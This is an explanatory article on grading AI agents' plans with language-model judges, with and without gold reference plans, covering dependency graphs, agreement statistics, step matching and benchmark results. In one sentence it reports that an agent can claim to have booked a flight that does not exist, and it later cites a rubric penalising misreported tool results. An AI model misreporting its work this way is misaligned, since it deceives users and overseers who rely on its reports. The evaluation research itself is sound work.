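# Judging generated plans with and without a gold reference

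## What is being graded, and what does the judge see?

A language model that acts on a user's behalf often starts by writing a plan that lists the steps to take, usually with a tool for each. The model that writes the plan is called the planner. Having people grade these plans is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to read the plan and grade it.

A reference-free judge reads the task, the available tools and the plan. A reference-based judge also reads a gold plan, which is a plan for the same task that people have accepted as correct. The two often grade the same plan differently, and it isn't obvious which to believe. To interpret the disagreement, we need to be clear about what a plan is, how it differs from what an agent later does, and how to tell whether two sets of grades match.

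### A plan and its dependency graph

Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, define a plan as an ordered list of steps with three parts each: a tool, an instruction for the tool, and a list of the earlier steps that must finish first. Their setting is the contact centre, the part of a company that handles customers' calls. One of their tasks asks for a comparison of two quality scores, for professionalism and for resolution procedures, in unresolved calls where sentiment turned from negative to positive. The planner has a tool that queries the company's database, a tool that searches call transcripts, and a language model for reshaping and combining results. The plan they accept as best runs roughly like this:

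| Step | Tool | Instruction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | Fetch the identifiers of unresolved calls | – |
| 2 | Transcripts | Among these, find calls where sentiment turned from negative to positive | 1 |
| 3 | Language model | Extract the identifiers of those calls | 2 |
| 4 | Database | Retrieve their scores for resolution procedures | 3 |
| 5 | Database | Retrieve their scores for professionalism | 3 |
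| 6 | Language model | Compare the two sets of scores | 4, 5 |

We can draw the last column as a dependency graph, with a dot for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that needs its output. The arrows can't form a cycle, because every step in the cycle would wait for another and none could start. A graph like this is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

Steps 4 and 5 both depend on step 3 but not on each other, so an agent can run them in either order or at the same time. Swapping them changes the list but not the graph. Such swaps already produce conflicting grades. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a bank customer asks whether a purchase looks abnormal. The gold plan works out how unusual the time was, then how unusual the amount was, then combines the two. A planner wrote the first two steps in the opposite order. A rule-based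 scorer that compared the lists position by position gave the sequence 0.33 out of 1, while the judge model, QwQ-32B, gave it full marks. Both are defensible readings of "correct order", but only the judge's fits the graph.

Verma and colleagues call this shape a fan-in because several branches feed one step. Their five other plan shapes are the straight line, the fan-out, the diamond (a split that rejoins, like steps 3 to 6 above), optional enrichment and a loop-like pattern. Their gold plans are short, with two to five tool calls chosen from 8 to 19 tools. Some contact-centre plans are longer. Nathan and colleagues found that planners struggle with plans of more than four steps, which typically have 5 to 15 steps in their data.

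### The plan, the trajectory and the outcome

A plan is easy to confuse with what an agent does afterwards. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) prints the two side by side. In one task from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text, the plan is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent visited one countertop, went to a second, took a mug there, and then carried out the remaining steps. The record of these actions is the trajectory. The outcome is the final state of the household, in this case whether a clean mug is in the coffee machine.

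The agent's own report can also differ from the outcome. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists.

Trajectories often depart from plans. Oota and colleagues gave agents a plan as background text and let them act one step at a time. They then counted the trajectories that carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The share was 22–45% on three of their four benchmarks, and their detailed results include one model at only 12% on a set of software-repair tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and to 5–21% of plans with six or seven. These counts are somewhat uncertain, since two human annotators who judged whether 100 trajectories followed their plans agreed on only 71 of them.

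In the same study, a plan's grade was also a poor predictor of success on the task. Gemma-4-26B graded ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success never rose above 0.181. When agents revised DeepSeek-V4's plans as they went, the plans averaged 2.84 and the agents solved 64% of tasks. When DeepSeek-V4 instead wrote several rival plans per task, the average grade fell to 2.53 but success rose to 91%.

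These results are weak evidence against the importance of plan quality. The rival-plans method executes each candidate and keeps the best result, so it gets several attempts where the other method gets one. And when most grades are close to the maximum, they vary too little for a correlation to show much. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Three planners wrote plans and revised them after one round of critique from a judge (Gemini 3 Pro), and identical software ran both versions. The revised plans scored 3.4 to 5.5 points higher out of 100 on one benchmark of tool use and 0.03 to 0.07 higher in average reward on another, so better plans do help modestly. The final success rate also depends on tool failures, the behaviour of the environment and the agent's skill at recovering, which is the reason for grading the plan separately.

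### Plans that need no judge

A computer program can determine whether certain kinds of plans are valid. Researchers in classical planning write problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a PDDL description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and every possible action with its preconditions and effects. A valid plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, confirms that its preconditions hold in the current state, and tests whether the goal holds at the end.

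This kind of checker does not need a gold plan. Many different plans can solve one problem, and *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts every plan that passes VAL, the standard PDDL validator. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) goes further by using VAL's result to train a planner. A validator can also distinguish degrees of success. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a plan sound if an agent could execute it, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it reaches the goal at the lowest cost.

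Another option is to have an agent carry out the plan in an executable environment and then check the outcome. Running the tests can check a program repair, and looking in the database can check a booking change. However, this evaluates the plan only indirectly, because the outcome also depends on the agent.

For most plans in ordinary language, nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of steps such as "compare the two sets of scores". Translating the plan into PDDL first works well enough for small closed worlds. *LexiCon* (2025) asks planners for a fixed wording and maps any stray phrase to the known action with the most similar spelling, which requires a complete list of actions. When language models write the PDDL description themselves, the result usually parses but often means the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the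 descriptions were semantically correct. Current models probably do better, but a validator certifies only the translation, so someone still has to check that it matches what the user asked for.

Partial checks take little effort and are worth running. Nathan and colleagues use a small program to reject any plan whose dependencies form a circle or point to a later step. A judge is still needed because the program would accept a well-formed plan that answers a different question.

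### What a judge takes in and returns

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C). Here x is the item to grade, C is whatever context the developer supplies along with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The formula is almost trivial, but it makes one limit plain: x and C are all the evidence the judge has. If a plan relies on a database table that someone deleted yesterday, and neither the plan nor the context mentions the deletion, the judge can't know. (You and colleagues mostly survey judges that can run tools and look such things up.)

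The judge can give a score, a label or a preference between two plans. The ALFWorld study uses a score from 0 to 3. Verma and colleagues ask for four scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for the choice of tools, their parameters, the sequence and the coverage of the request, with a one-sentence reason for each. Sun and colleagues have the judge label a plan correct or incorrect, alongside a graded score. When judges compare two plans, they sometimes favour whichever comes first, so *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs every comparison in both orders and records a tie if the winner changes.

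These forms can't be reliably converted into one another. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

What goes into C is the main subject from here on, and three versions of it recur.

**Task and plan only.** The judge receives the request, the list of tools and the plan. Oota and colleagues withhold the trajectory and instruct the judge to decide whether the plan was a good strategy when the planner wrote it, regardless of what happened later.

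**Task, plan and gold plan.** Verma and colleagues add the gold sequence of tool calls as a reference block and keep the rest of the input the same. The same judges grade the same plans both ways, so any systematic change in the grades comes from the reference and the prompt that introduces it. Developers differ in how much authority they give the gold plan. Sun and colleagues, for example, tell their judge not to count a departure from the reference as an error if the alternative is feasible and respects the constraints.

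Some judges see the task, the plan being graded and a rubric that lists separate criteria. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from a research idea and a known plan for carrying it out. A judge, o4-mini, then grades other plans for the same idea against that rubric, one section at a time. The judge never sees the known plan, but the rubric contains some of that plan's content.

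Real systems often mix these approaches. Nearly every judge prompt contains some general criteria, and Nathan and colleagues combine a seven-part rubric with a gold plan. For any judge, the useful question is what information it receives about the particular task beyond the request itself.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of plans that two graders grade the same. It works for two judges, or for a judge and a person.

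Precision and recall work well for comparing a plan with a gold plan. Suppose a planner writes five steps for the contact-centre task, and four of them do the same work as steps in the six-step gold plan. Precision is the share of the planner's steps that match, 4/5 or 80%. Recall is the share of the gold steps that the planner covered, 4/6 or 67%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here, and is high only when both are high. On Nathan and colleagues' seven-point scale, that plan would rate "Acceptable", which requires more than 60%; "Good" requires more than 75%. The same measures can describe how well a judge catches bad plans. Precision is then the share of flagged plans that are bad, and recall is the share of bad plans that the judge flags.

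Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares orderings. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two judges rank five planners identically except that first and second are swapped, as are fourth and fifth, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, a judge that always grades one point lower than another judge has a ρ of 1 with that judge, even though their percent agreement is zero.

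Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects percent agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders assigned their usual mix of grades at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Verma and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial".

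The correction bites hardest when nearly all plans are good. Take 100 plans, graded by a person and by a judge:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: good** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **Person: bad** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The person and the judge agree on 92 of 100 plans, so p_o = 0.92. But each labels 95% of the plans "good", so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. This gives κ = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. If each had labeled half the plans "good", with the same eight disagreements, p_e would have been 0.5 and κ would have been 0.84.

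Some studies report high raw agreement with a much lower κ. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checking edited texts agreed on 98% of them, but κ was 0.00 because one of them answered yes every time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports 78.6% exact agreement with a κ of −0.11. Verma and colleagues report average agreement of 92.6% among six judges working without a gold plan, but a κ of only 0.559. They attribute the high agreement to their prompt, which made full marks the default.

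Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and researchers disagree about how to handle it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for lopsided samples and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK. With two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.84 for both the table above and the balanced case. PABAK is reasonable if the worry is that κ makes two careful graders look careless. But if the judge's job is to catch bad plans, PABAK hides what matters, which is that the judge in the table let four of the five bad plans through.

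## What does a judge measure when it has no gold plan?

A judge without a gold plan measures whether a plan looks sound, given the request, the tools and what the judge model learned in training. That is enough for some criteria, such as whether the plan has a circular dependency in which step 3 waits for step 5 while step 5 waits for step 3. For others, such as whether the plan leaves out something important, the judge's knowledge of the field limits how accurate the grade can be.

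### From plan to score

Oota and colleagues published the plan judge's full prompt in their September 2026 study, so we can follow the whole procedure.

The judge first has to find the plan. It looks for the first section labeled PLAN. If there is none, it may infer the plan from the agent's opening reasoning, and if that fails too, it must answer that it cannot find a plan. It must not fill gaps with steps the agent took later.

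The judge works from the user's goal, the tools that were available when the planner wrote the plan, and the plan itself. The researchers withhold the execution record, and the prompt repeats the ban in words: no actions, tool outputs, errors, later revisions or final answers. The judge then applies six criteria:

- Goal coverage: does the plan deal with every important part of the request?
- Tool selection: does it choose suitable tools, and only tools that exist?
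- Tool feasibility: do the planned calls fit the tools' descriptions and required inputs?
- Step structure: are the steps clear, actionable and in a logical order?
- Use of available information: does the plan avoid looking up what the user has already supplied?
- Efficiency: is it a reasonable strategy given the resources, and not just a possible one?

Finally, the judge lists the flaws, ties them to particular steps where it can, and gives a score from 0 to 3. A plan scores 3 if it is feasible and efficient, with nothing important missing and nothing superfluous. It scores 2 if it has minor faults, such as a vague step or a small omission, 1 if its faults could stop it from working, and 0 if it doesn't meaningfully address the goal or can't be carried out.

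Gemma-4-26B graded the plans of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4 graded Gemma's, so no model graded its own plans. The team never pooled the two judges' scores. The team reports no human check of the plan-quality judge, so we don't know how often a person would have given the same score.

A planner that hedges sensibly against what it doesn't know can also score worse under these criteria than one that makes a single confident guess. On ALFWorld, nine of the ten average scores that the study lists lie between 2.44 and 2.84. The exception is a set of plans in which Qwen3.6 proposed several rival routes for each task. These averaged only 1.94, yet they led to the highest success rate of any method with that model, 79%. The extra attempts explain part of the success. The low score probably has to do with the criteria, which take marks off for unnecessary steps and unsupported assumptions.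 One of the plans with rival routes, written by a planner that didn't know where the tomato was, has one route that starts at the fridge and another that starts at the countertop, so at least one route will be wasted.

### Why the judge may not use the outcome

The outcome also depends on how the agent uses the plan. The judge gave DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans an average score of 2.84 both when the agent revised them as it went and when it only received them as background text, but the agent solved 64% of the tasks in the first case and 48% in the second. A judge shown these results might score the second set of plans lower, even though the two sets scored the same when it read the plans alone.

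Luck is another reason. A plan to take the mug from the countertop fails if the mug is in a cupboard, but the planner may have had no information about where it was. A fair grade depends on whether the countertop was a sensible place to look first.

The weak correlation between grades and success in the same study would also be circular, and therefore meaningless, if the judge had raised its grades for some plans because they had worked.

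The ban has a drawback, which is easier to see in the prompt this one was based on, from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That prompt gives the judge the whole execution record but tells it to ignore the record when grading the initial plan. This is a weaker safeguard, since a model may be swayed by text it has been told to disregard. But it lets the judge grade revised plans too, and for those the judge is supposed to read the errors that led to the revision. One of the sample faults in the prompt is an agent that failed at the first two steps and then wrote out the same plan again. The judge needs the record of those failures to see that repeating the plan was a bad idea, because the plan's text has nothing wrong with it.

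### What the judge has to know

The usual criteria differ a lot in how much a judge must know to apply them. The table sorts them accordingly and gives an invented example of a fault for each, set in the contact-centre plan, which compares two quality scores for unresolved calls.

| Criterion | What the judge needs | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The plan | A step has no instruction |
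| Acyclic dependencies | The plan | Two steps wait for each other |
| Redundancy | The plan | Two steps fetch the same call identifiers |
| Tool existence | The plan and the tool list | A step calls a tool that isn't on the list |
| Tool choice | How the tools behave | A step searches the transcripts for a score that is in the database |
| Feasibility | What each tool accepts and returns | A step passes transcript text to a database that accepts only identifiers |
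| Completeness | The request and the domain | The plan never limits the comparison to unresolved calls |

How much a judge needs to know can vary within a single criterion. A judge can spot an exact repeat just by reading the plan, but it has to know more to tell whether a second search is wasteful or a useful check. This varies most for completeness. Anyone can see that a plan ignores a condition the user stated, but noticing a missing step that nobody mentioned takes experience in the field.

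A short program could do most of the checking in the first four rows. A language model is worth using mainly for the last three, where it is also most likely to lack the knowledge it needs. A gold plan supplies some of that knowledge, but it helps more with some criteria than with others.

An early list of such criteria comes from January 2024. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, introduced UltraTool, a benchmark of 5,824 requests in 22 domains such as flights, hotels and alarms. They grade plans on six dimensions:

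- Accuracy: the plan fits the user's aims.
- Completeness: it covers every task and constraint in the request.
- Executability: the steps are logical and can be carried out in sequence.
- Syntactic soundness: the language is grammatical.
- Structural rationality: the tasks and subtasks form a well-organised tree.
- Efficiency: the plan is concise and no more complicated than it has to be.

In UltraTool, the judge, GPT-4, doesn't score tool choice because the planners write their plans before they see any tools. GPT-4 gets no tool list either, so "executability" can only mean that the steps make sense in principle.

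These criteria need no reference, but UltraTool's judge, GPT-4, read a gold plan along with each plan it graded. The prompt gave the gold plan's score as 8 out of 10. UltraTool therefore offers early reference-free criteria but doesn't test whether a judge can apply them without a reference. Experts' scores on 140 outputs correlated highly with GPT-4's, but that agreement doesn't test reference-free judging either, because the experts also saw the reference.

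The scores still show that surface criteria do little to separate strong models from weak ones. On the English tasks, scored out of 100, GPT-4 beat the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B by 15 points on completeness (76.2 to 61.1) but by only 2 on syntactic soundness (85.2 to 83.2). LLaMA2-13B had the highest syntactic soundness score, 89.0, though it was well behind GPT-4 overall. Nearly all of today's models write fluent plans, so a criterion like this mostly raises every model's score by about the same amount.

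### How well reference-free judges find errors

The framework of Jia and colleagues, called Agent GPA for "goal, plan, action", offers a more direct test. Most of the team work at the data company Snowflake. They released the framework in October 2025 and later revised it with further experiments. It has seven metrics:

- Goal fulfilment: does the result satisfy the user?
- Plan quality: is the plan a good way to reach the goal?
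- Tool selection: did the agent choose the right tool for each subtask?
- Plan adherence: did the agent do what it planned?
- Tool calling: were the inputs to each tool valid, and did the agent read the outputs correctly?
- Logical consistency: does each step follow from what came before?
- Execution efficiency: did the agent avoid wasted work?

Each metric has its own prompt, gives a score from 0 to 3, and uses no reference. Only plan quality and tool selection measure the plan itself.

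The test material was TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent records in which experts had marked the errors. The 117 records from GAIA, a set of general questions that require web research, contain 570 errors. The other 31, from SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, contain 239. Two annotators assigned each GAIA error to one or more metrics according to its root cause, and a third checked their work.

The team developed their prompts on half of the GAIA records and tested them on the other 59, which contain 281 errors. The judge model was Claude Sonnet 4. Three people read the judges' output and decided whether it identified each error. Together, six judges (all but goal fulfilment) caught 267 of the 281 errors, or 95%, and pointed to the right place in the record for 241. A single judge with one general prompt caught at most 154 and located at most 138. The gap was similarly wide for minor errors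 (81% against at most 30%) and medium ones (97% against at most 44%).

Some of this advantage may come from reading each record six times instead of once. A fairer comparison would run the general judge six times and pool its findings, but neither of the team's two baselines does this.

The 95% is also nearly irrelevant to plan judging. Only 14 of the 281 errors were faults of plan quality, so the six judges could have missed every one of them and still have scored 95%. The results for each judge are more useful:

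| Judge | Errors in its area | Recall | Precision | κ with human scores | α over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 128 | 97% | 88% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97% | 65% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 37% | 0.50 | 0.63 |

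(The last column is Krippendorff's α, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. Here each run of the same judge counts as a rater, so it measures how consistent the judge is with itself.)

Plan quality comes last in every column, but with so few errors the figures are imprecise. The judge caught 10 of 14 errors, a recall of 71%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%. On the development half it caught 15 of 17. Its precision was 37%, with 10 correct flags out of 27. Jia and colleagues point out that the TRAIL annotations are incomplete, so some of the false alarms may be real faults that the annotators missed. That is plausible, although it applies to the other five judges as well. Precision is also lower because plan faults are rare, so even a modest number of false alarms can outnumber the real hits.

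The small sample of 14 errors can't fully explain why plan quality ranks last. It also ranks last on the two measures of agreement, which compare scores for whole records and so don't depend on those errors. I would expect this, because a bad tool call often leaves an error message, whereas a judge has to predict what a bad plan would lead to.

The revised version reports two ways to improve the judge. One is GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites prompts based on the mistakes they produce. To measure its effect, the team replaced the human readers with a language model that applied a stricter standard for what counted as catching an error, so the results aren't comparable with the 71% above. Under this standard, the hand-written prompt caught 52.4% of the 14 plan-quality errors and the optimised one caught 76.2%, a gain of about three errors.

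The other method, OpenEvolve, searches for prompts that reduce the spread in scores between runs. It raised α for plan quality from 0.63 to 0.81, mainly by making the scoring rules more detailed. But it didn't optimize for closeness to human scores, so the judge's scores can be consistent and still be wrong.

Jia and colleagues also found that the plan-quality judge seldom flagged the same records as the other judges, and they conclude that it detects a distinct kind of failure. That may well be true, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, because a judge that rarely flags anything will overlap little with the others no matter what it detects.

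The team has no plan-quality results for SWE-bench because the agent there wrote no visible plan. They used only the judges for logical consistency, tool calling and execution efficiency. With optimised prompts, the first two caught 83% and 85% of the errors in their areas. Snowflake's own data agent didn't show its plans either, so all the evidence on plan quality comes from a single agent system answering GAIA questions.

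### Telling good trajectories from near misses

Another way to test a judge is to show it two attempts at the same task and ask which is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs from April 2026. The judge reads complete trajectories, including tool calls and their results, rather than plans alone. It has no reference, but it can compare the two attempts with each other.

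The worse trajectory in each pair is a distractor meant to look good. Wang and colleagues obtained the trajectories in three ways. About 70% are ordinary runs by various models, with many natural mistakes. Another 8% contain faults inserted by fixed rules, such as a dropped budget limit, a broken dependency between steps, an arithmetic slip or a repeat of a failed call. For the remaining 22%, a language model introduced one fault into a high-scoring trajectory, such as relying on a condition the user had since changed. It edited only the agent's text and left the tool calls and results as they were. The team also matched pairs for length and style so that a judge couldn't score well by choosing the longer or tidier trajectory.

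Three language-model judges scored every trajectory to decide which one in each pair was better, and a further check removed pairs with inconsistent results. Two people then compared a sample of 291 pairs. They agreed least on complex planning (κ = 0.71) and most on safety refusals (κ = 0.86), so planning is harder for people to judge too.

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. Some were general language models, and others were reward models, which developers train specifically to score or compare outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

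| Task family | Pairs | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Best of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.8% |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 68.8% |
| Recovery from errors | 361 | 73.8% | 69.4% | 75.4% |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | 63.7% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
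| Safety refusal | 51 | 55.9% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average over the seven rows, at 70.0%, but no evaluator was best on every row, and the rankings within a row are noisy. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest on easy multi-turn planning, and GPT-5's 45.8% on 73 hard pairs is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. All these judges are at least a year old, and current models would probably do better.

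The effect of length depends on how one measures it. When length is measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes, accuracy was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens and fell sharply for the longest inputs. Beyond 32,000 tokens, several evaluators did worse than chance. General language models declined the most, probably because they read both trajectories at once, while many reward models score them one at a time. Few pairs are that long, though. Even in the family with the longest trajectories, a pair averages about 13,000 tokens.

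The language models judged 60% of trajectories correctly at 1 to 5 turns, 72% at 16 to 20 turns, and 66% above 30. Short trajectories come largely from the task family with irrelevant or missing tools, which is hard for reasons unrelated to length. The reward models' accuracy fell to 52% above 30 turns. So long trajectories do reduce accuracy, but the mix of tasks also affects it.

Some of the typical mistakes could also affect a judge that reads only plans. When a user changed the request midway, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original one. Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer, and they could favor a padded plan for the same reason. Other mistakes have no counterpart in a plan. For example, the planning rubric gives its lowest score for misreporting a tool's result, which an agent can't do before it has called the tool.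 The accuracy figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well the same models would compare plans.

A judge with 70% accuracy can still be useful. On a separate benchmark of tool calls, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times and had a judge, Qwen-Plus, choose one attempt without seeing a reference answer. Its choices scored 55.1, compared with 49.3 for random choices and 61.5 for perfect ones, so the judge achieved nearly half of the possible gain.

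## How does a judge compare a plan with a gold plan?

A common method is step matching. The judge splits both plans into steps, decides which pairs of steps do the same thing, and uses the number of pairs to compute precision (the share of the generated plan's steps that match), recall (the share of the gold plan's steps that match) and F1. Deciding whether two steps match is harder than computing the scores.

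*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites. The user wants to know how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. A person recorded the gold steps while doing the task on an online map. GPT-4o-mini wrote its plan before taking any action.

| Gold steps | Generated plan | Match? |
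|---|---|---|
| Open the directions form | Open the directions form | Yes |
| Enter MIT as the start | Enter MIT as the start | Yes |
| Enter Harvard as the destination | Enter Harvard as the destination | Yes |
| Choose travel on foot | – | Missing |
| Press "Go" | Press "Go" | Yes |
| – | Note the walking time | Extra |
| Press "Reverse Directions" | Enter Harvard as the start | Arguable |
| Enter the airport as the destination | Enter the airport as the destination | Yes |
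| Press "Go" | Press "Go" | Yes |
| – | Note the driving time | Extra |

Six pairs clearly match, so precision is 6/9 (67%), recall is 6/8 (75%) and F1 is 71%. In the arguable pair, the gold step is to put Harvard in the start box with the "reverse" button, and the generated step is to type it there, which has the same result. If the judge accepts this pair, F1 rises to 82%.

All steps also count equally. A plan that omits the step of choosing travel on foot loses one gold step in eight, as it would for any other omission, even though the map then returns the wrong time for the walk. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) weights each missing or extra tool by its importance, which depends on how central the tool is in a graph of all the solution templates. This helps if the tools that are important in general are also important for the task at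 hand.

Shahnovsky and Dror report only recall, which they call the step success rate, and they apply it to what agents did rather than to their plans. Their step-by-step agent matched 82% of the gold steps, and their agent that planned everything in advance matched 58%. People needed about 8 steps per task, while the agents took 15 and 20 respectively. A rough calculation from these averages gives a precision of only about 43% and 23%, so the agents did a lot of wasted or irrelevant work that recall doesn't measure. Low recall also doesn't always mean failure, since the agent that planned in advance matched just 63% of the gold steps on the tasks it completed.

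### Deciding whether two steps match

For single steps, Shahnovsky and Dror tell the judge to return 1 if both steps express the same intent and 0 otherwise. The judge should ignore capitals, spacing and punctuation, but a real difference in detail, such as a different date, makes the answer 0. "Search for flights" and "find flights" count as the same. These rules settle the easy cases but not the "reverse" button, where the intent could be to press that button or to make Harvard the starting point.

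For whole trajectories, a separate prompt has the judge go through the gold steps in order and pair each with the first equivalent agent step that is still unused. Each gold step can match only once, and if the person repeated an action, the agent must repeat it as often. Otherwise an agent that pressed "Go" once could get credit for both routes. Shahnovsky and Dror cite earlier work showing that language models are good at judging similarity of meaning, but report no human check of these matches.

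One-to-one matching can penalize a plan for using a different level of detail from the gold plan. If a planner splits one gold step into two, at most one of the halves can match, and perhaps neither will, since neither expresses the whole intent. If neither does, the plan loses both precision and recall, although it does the same work.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, allow for this. They study web agents on 104 tasks and use two decision trees to compare plans. One tree takes each gold step and asks up to three questions:

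1. Does exactly one generated step do the same work? If so, it is a perfect match.
2. If not, does a generated step do only part of it? That is a partial match.
3. If not, do several generated steps do the work together? Then the gold step is decomposed. Otherwise it is missing.

In the other tree, the judge marks each generated step as matched if it corresponds to any gold step in any of these ways, and as unmatched otherwise.

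A filter for cars made before 2015 only partly satisfies a gold step that asks for Audis made between 1992 and 2015. A plan decomposes the gold step "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" if it first selects the top result and then adds it. One unmatched plan step is a second search in case the first finds no suitable game guide. The tree treats such a step as redundant or irrelevant, though it may be a sensible precaution.

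In the main experiment, from March 2026, gpt-5-nano wrote the plans, either in plain language or in the style of PDDL, and also assigned the labels:

| | Plain language | PDDL style |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold steps:** perfect match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Partial match | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Decomposed | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| **Generated steps:** matched | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| Unmatched | 29.4% | 15.4% |

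Precision is the share of generated steps that are matched, and recall is the share of gold steps that are matched. Both depend on which labels count as a match. For the plain-language plans, recall is 61% if only perfect matches count, 90% if decomposed steps also count, and 96% if partial matches count too. The gold plans average 3.04 steps and the plain-language plans 5.51, so F1 would be roughly 43% with perfect matches only and 81% with all three labels. Two studies that count different labels could therefore report very different F1 scores for the same plans.

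A judge has good reason to count decomposed steps. Aghzal and colleagues found that 68% of the decompositions in plain-language plans, and 73% in PDDL-style plans, turned a subgoal the agent couldn't carry out into steps it could. But splitting an already compact step sometimes made it harder to carry out.

The reliability of these labels is unknown. Aghzal and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano's judgments with their own on samples of 50, but only for execution, not for the comparison of plans. They agreed with it 82% of the time (41 of 50) on whether the agent had achieved a subgoal on the web page, and 86% of the time (43 of 50) on whether it had completed the whole task. Agreement on the labels could well be lower, because the boundary between a partial and a decomposed match is often unclear.

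A program can also match the steps without a judge. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) grade plans for household and office tasks this way in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark...*. Their program represents the words of each step as vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. It pairs each gold step with the most similar unused step in the plan, gives zero for every unpaired step on either side, and divides the total similarity by the number of steps in the longer plan. This method gives partial credit and is fully repeatable, but it relies on wording, which is an imperfect guide to whether two steps do the same work.

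At the other extreme, some judges don't match steps. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) trains planners with a reward from a judge that reads both plans and returns one similarity score from 0 to 1. Its scale defines 0 as a plan with no approach or reasoning steps in common with the gold plan, so a valid plan that solves the problem another way should score 0. The judge used by Nathan and colleagues falls in between, because it matches steps and computes the percentages within a single prompt.

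### Scoring the order

F1 ignores order, so a plan with all the gold steps in reverse gets 100%. The last four steps of the contact-centre plan can show how the usual order scores differ. Step A extracts the call identifiers, B and C fetch the two quality scores in either order, and D compares the scores.

| Plan | Position by position | Longest common subsequence | Kendall's τ, rescaled | Dependency edges |
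|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C B D (harmless swap) | 50% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| X A B C D (extra first step) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A B D (C missing) | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| D A B C (comparison comes first) | 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The judge can compare the plans **position by position**, matching first step with first step and second with second. An extra step at the start shifts every later step and can reduce the score to zero. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) uses this method on TaskBench, a benchmark of tool-use plans. A judge found that, on average, 74% of steps matched the gold step in the same position, and that 59% of plans matched completely. The paper rejects text-overlap scores partly because they penalise a planner for splitting or merging steps. That objection also applies to position scoring, since splitting an early step misaligns everything after it.

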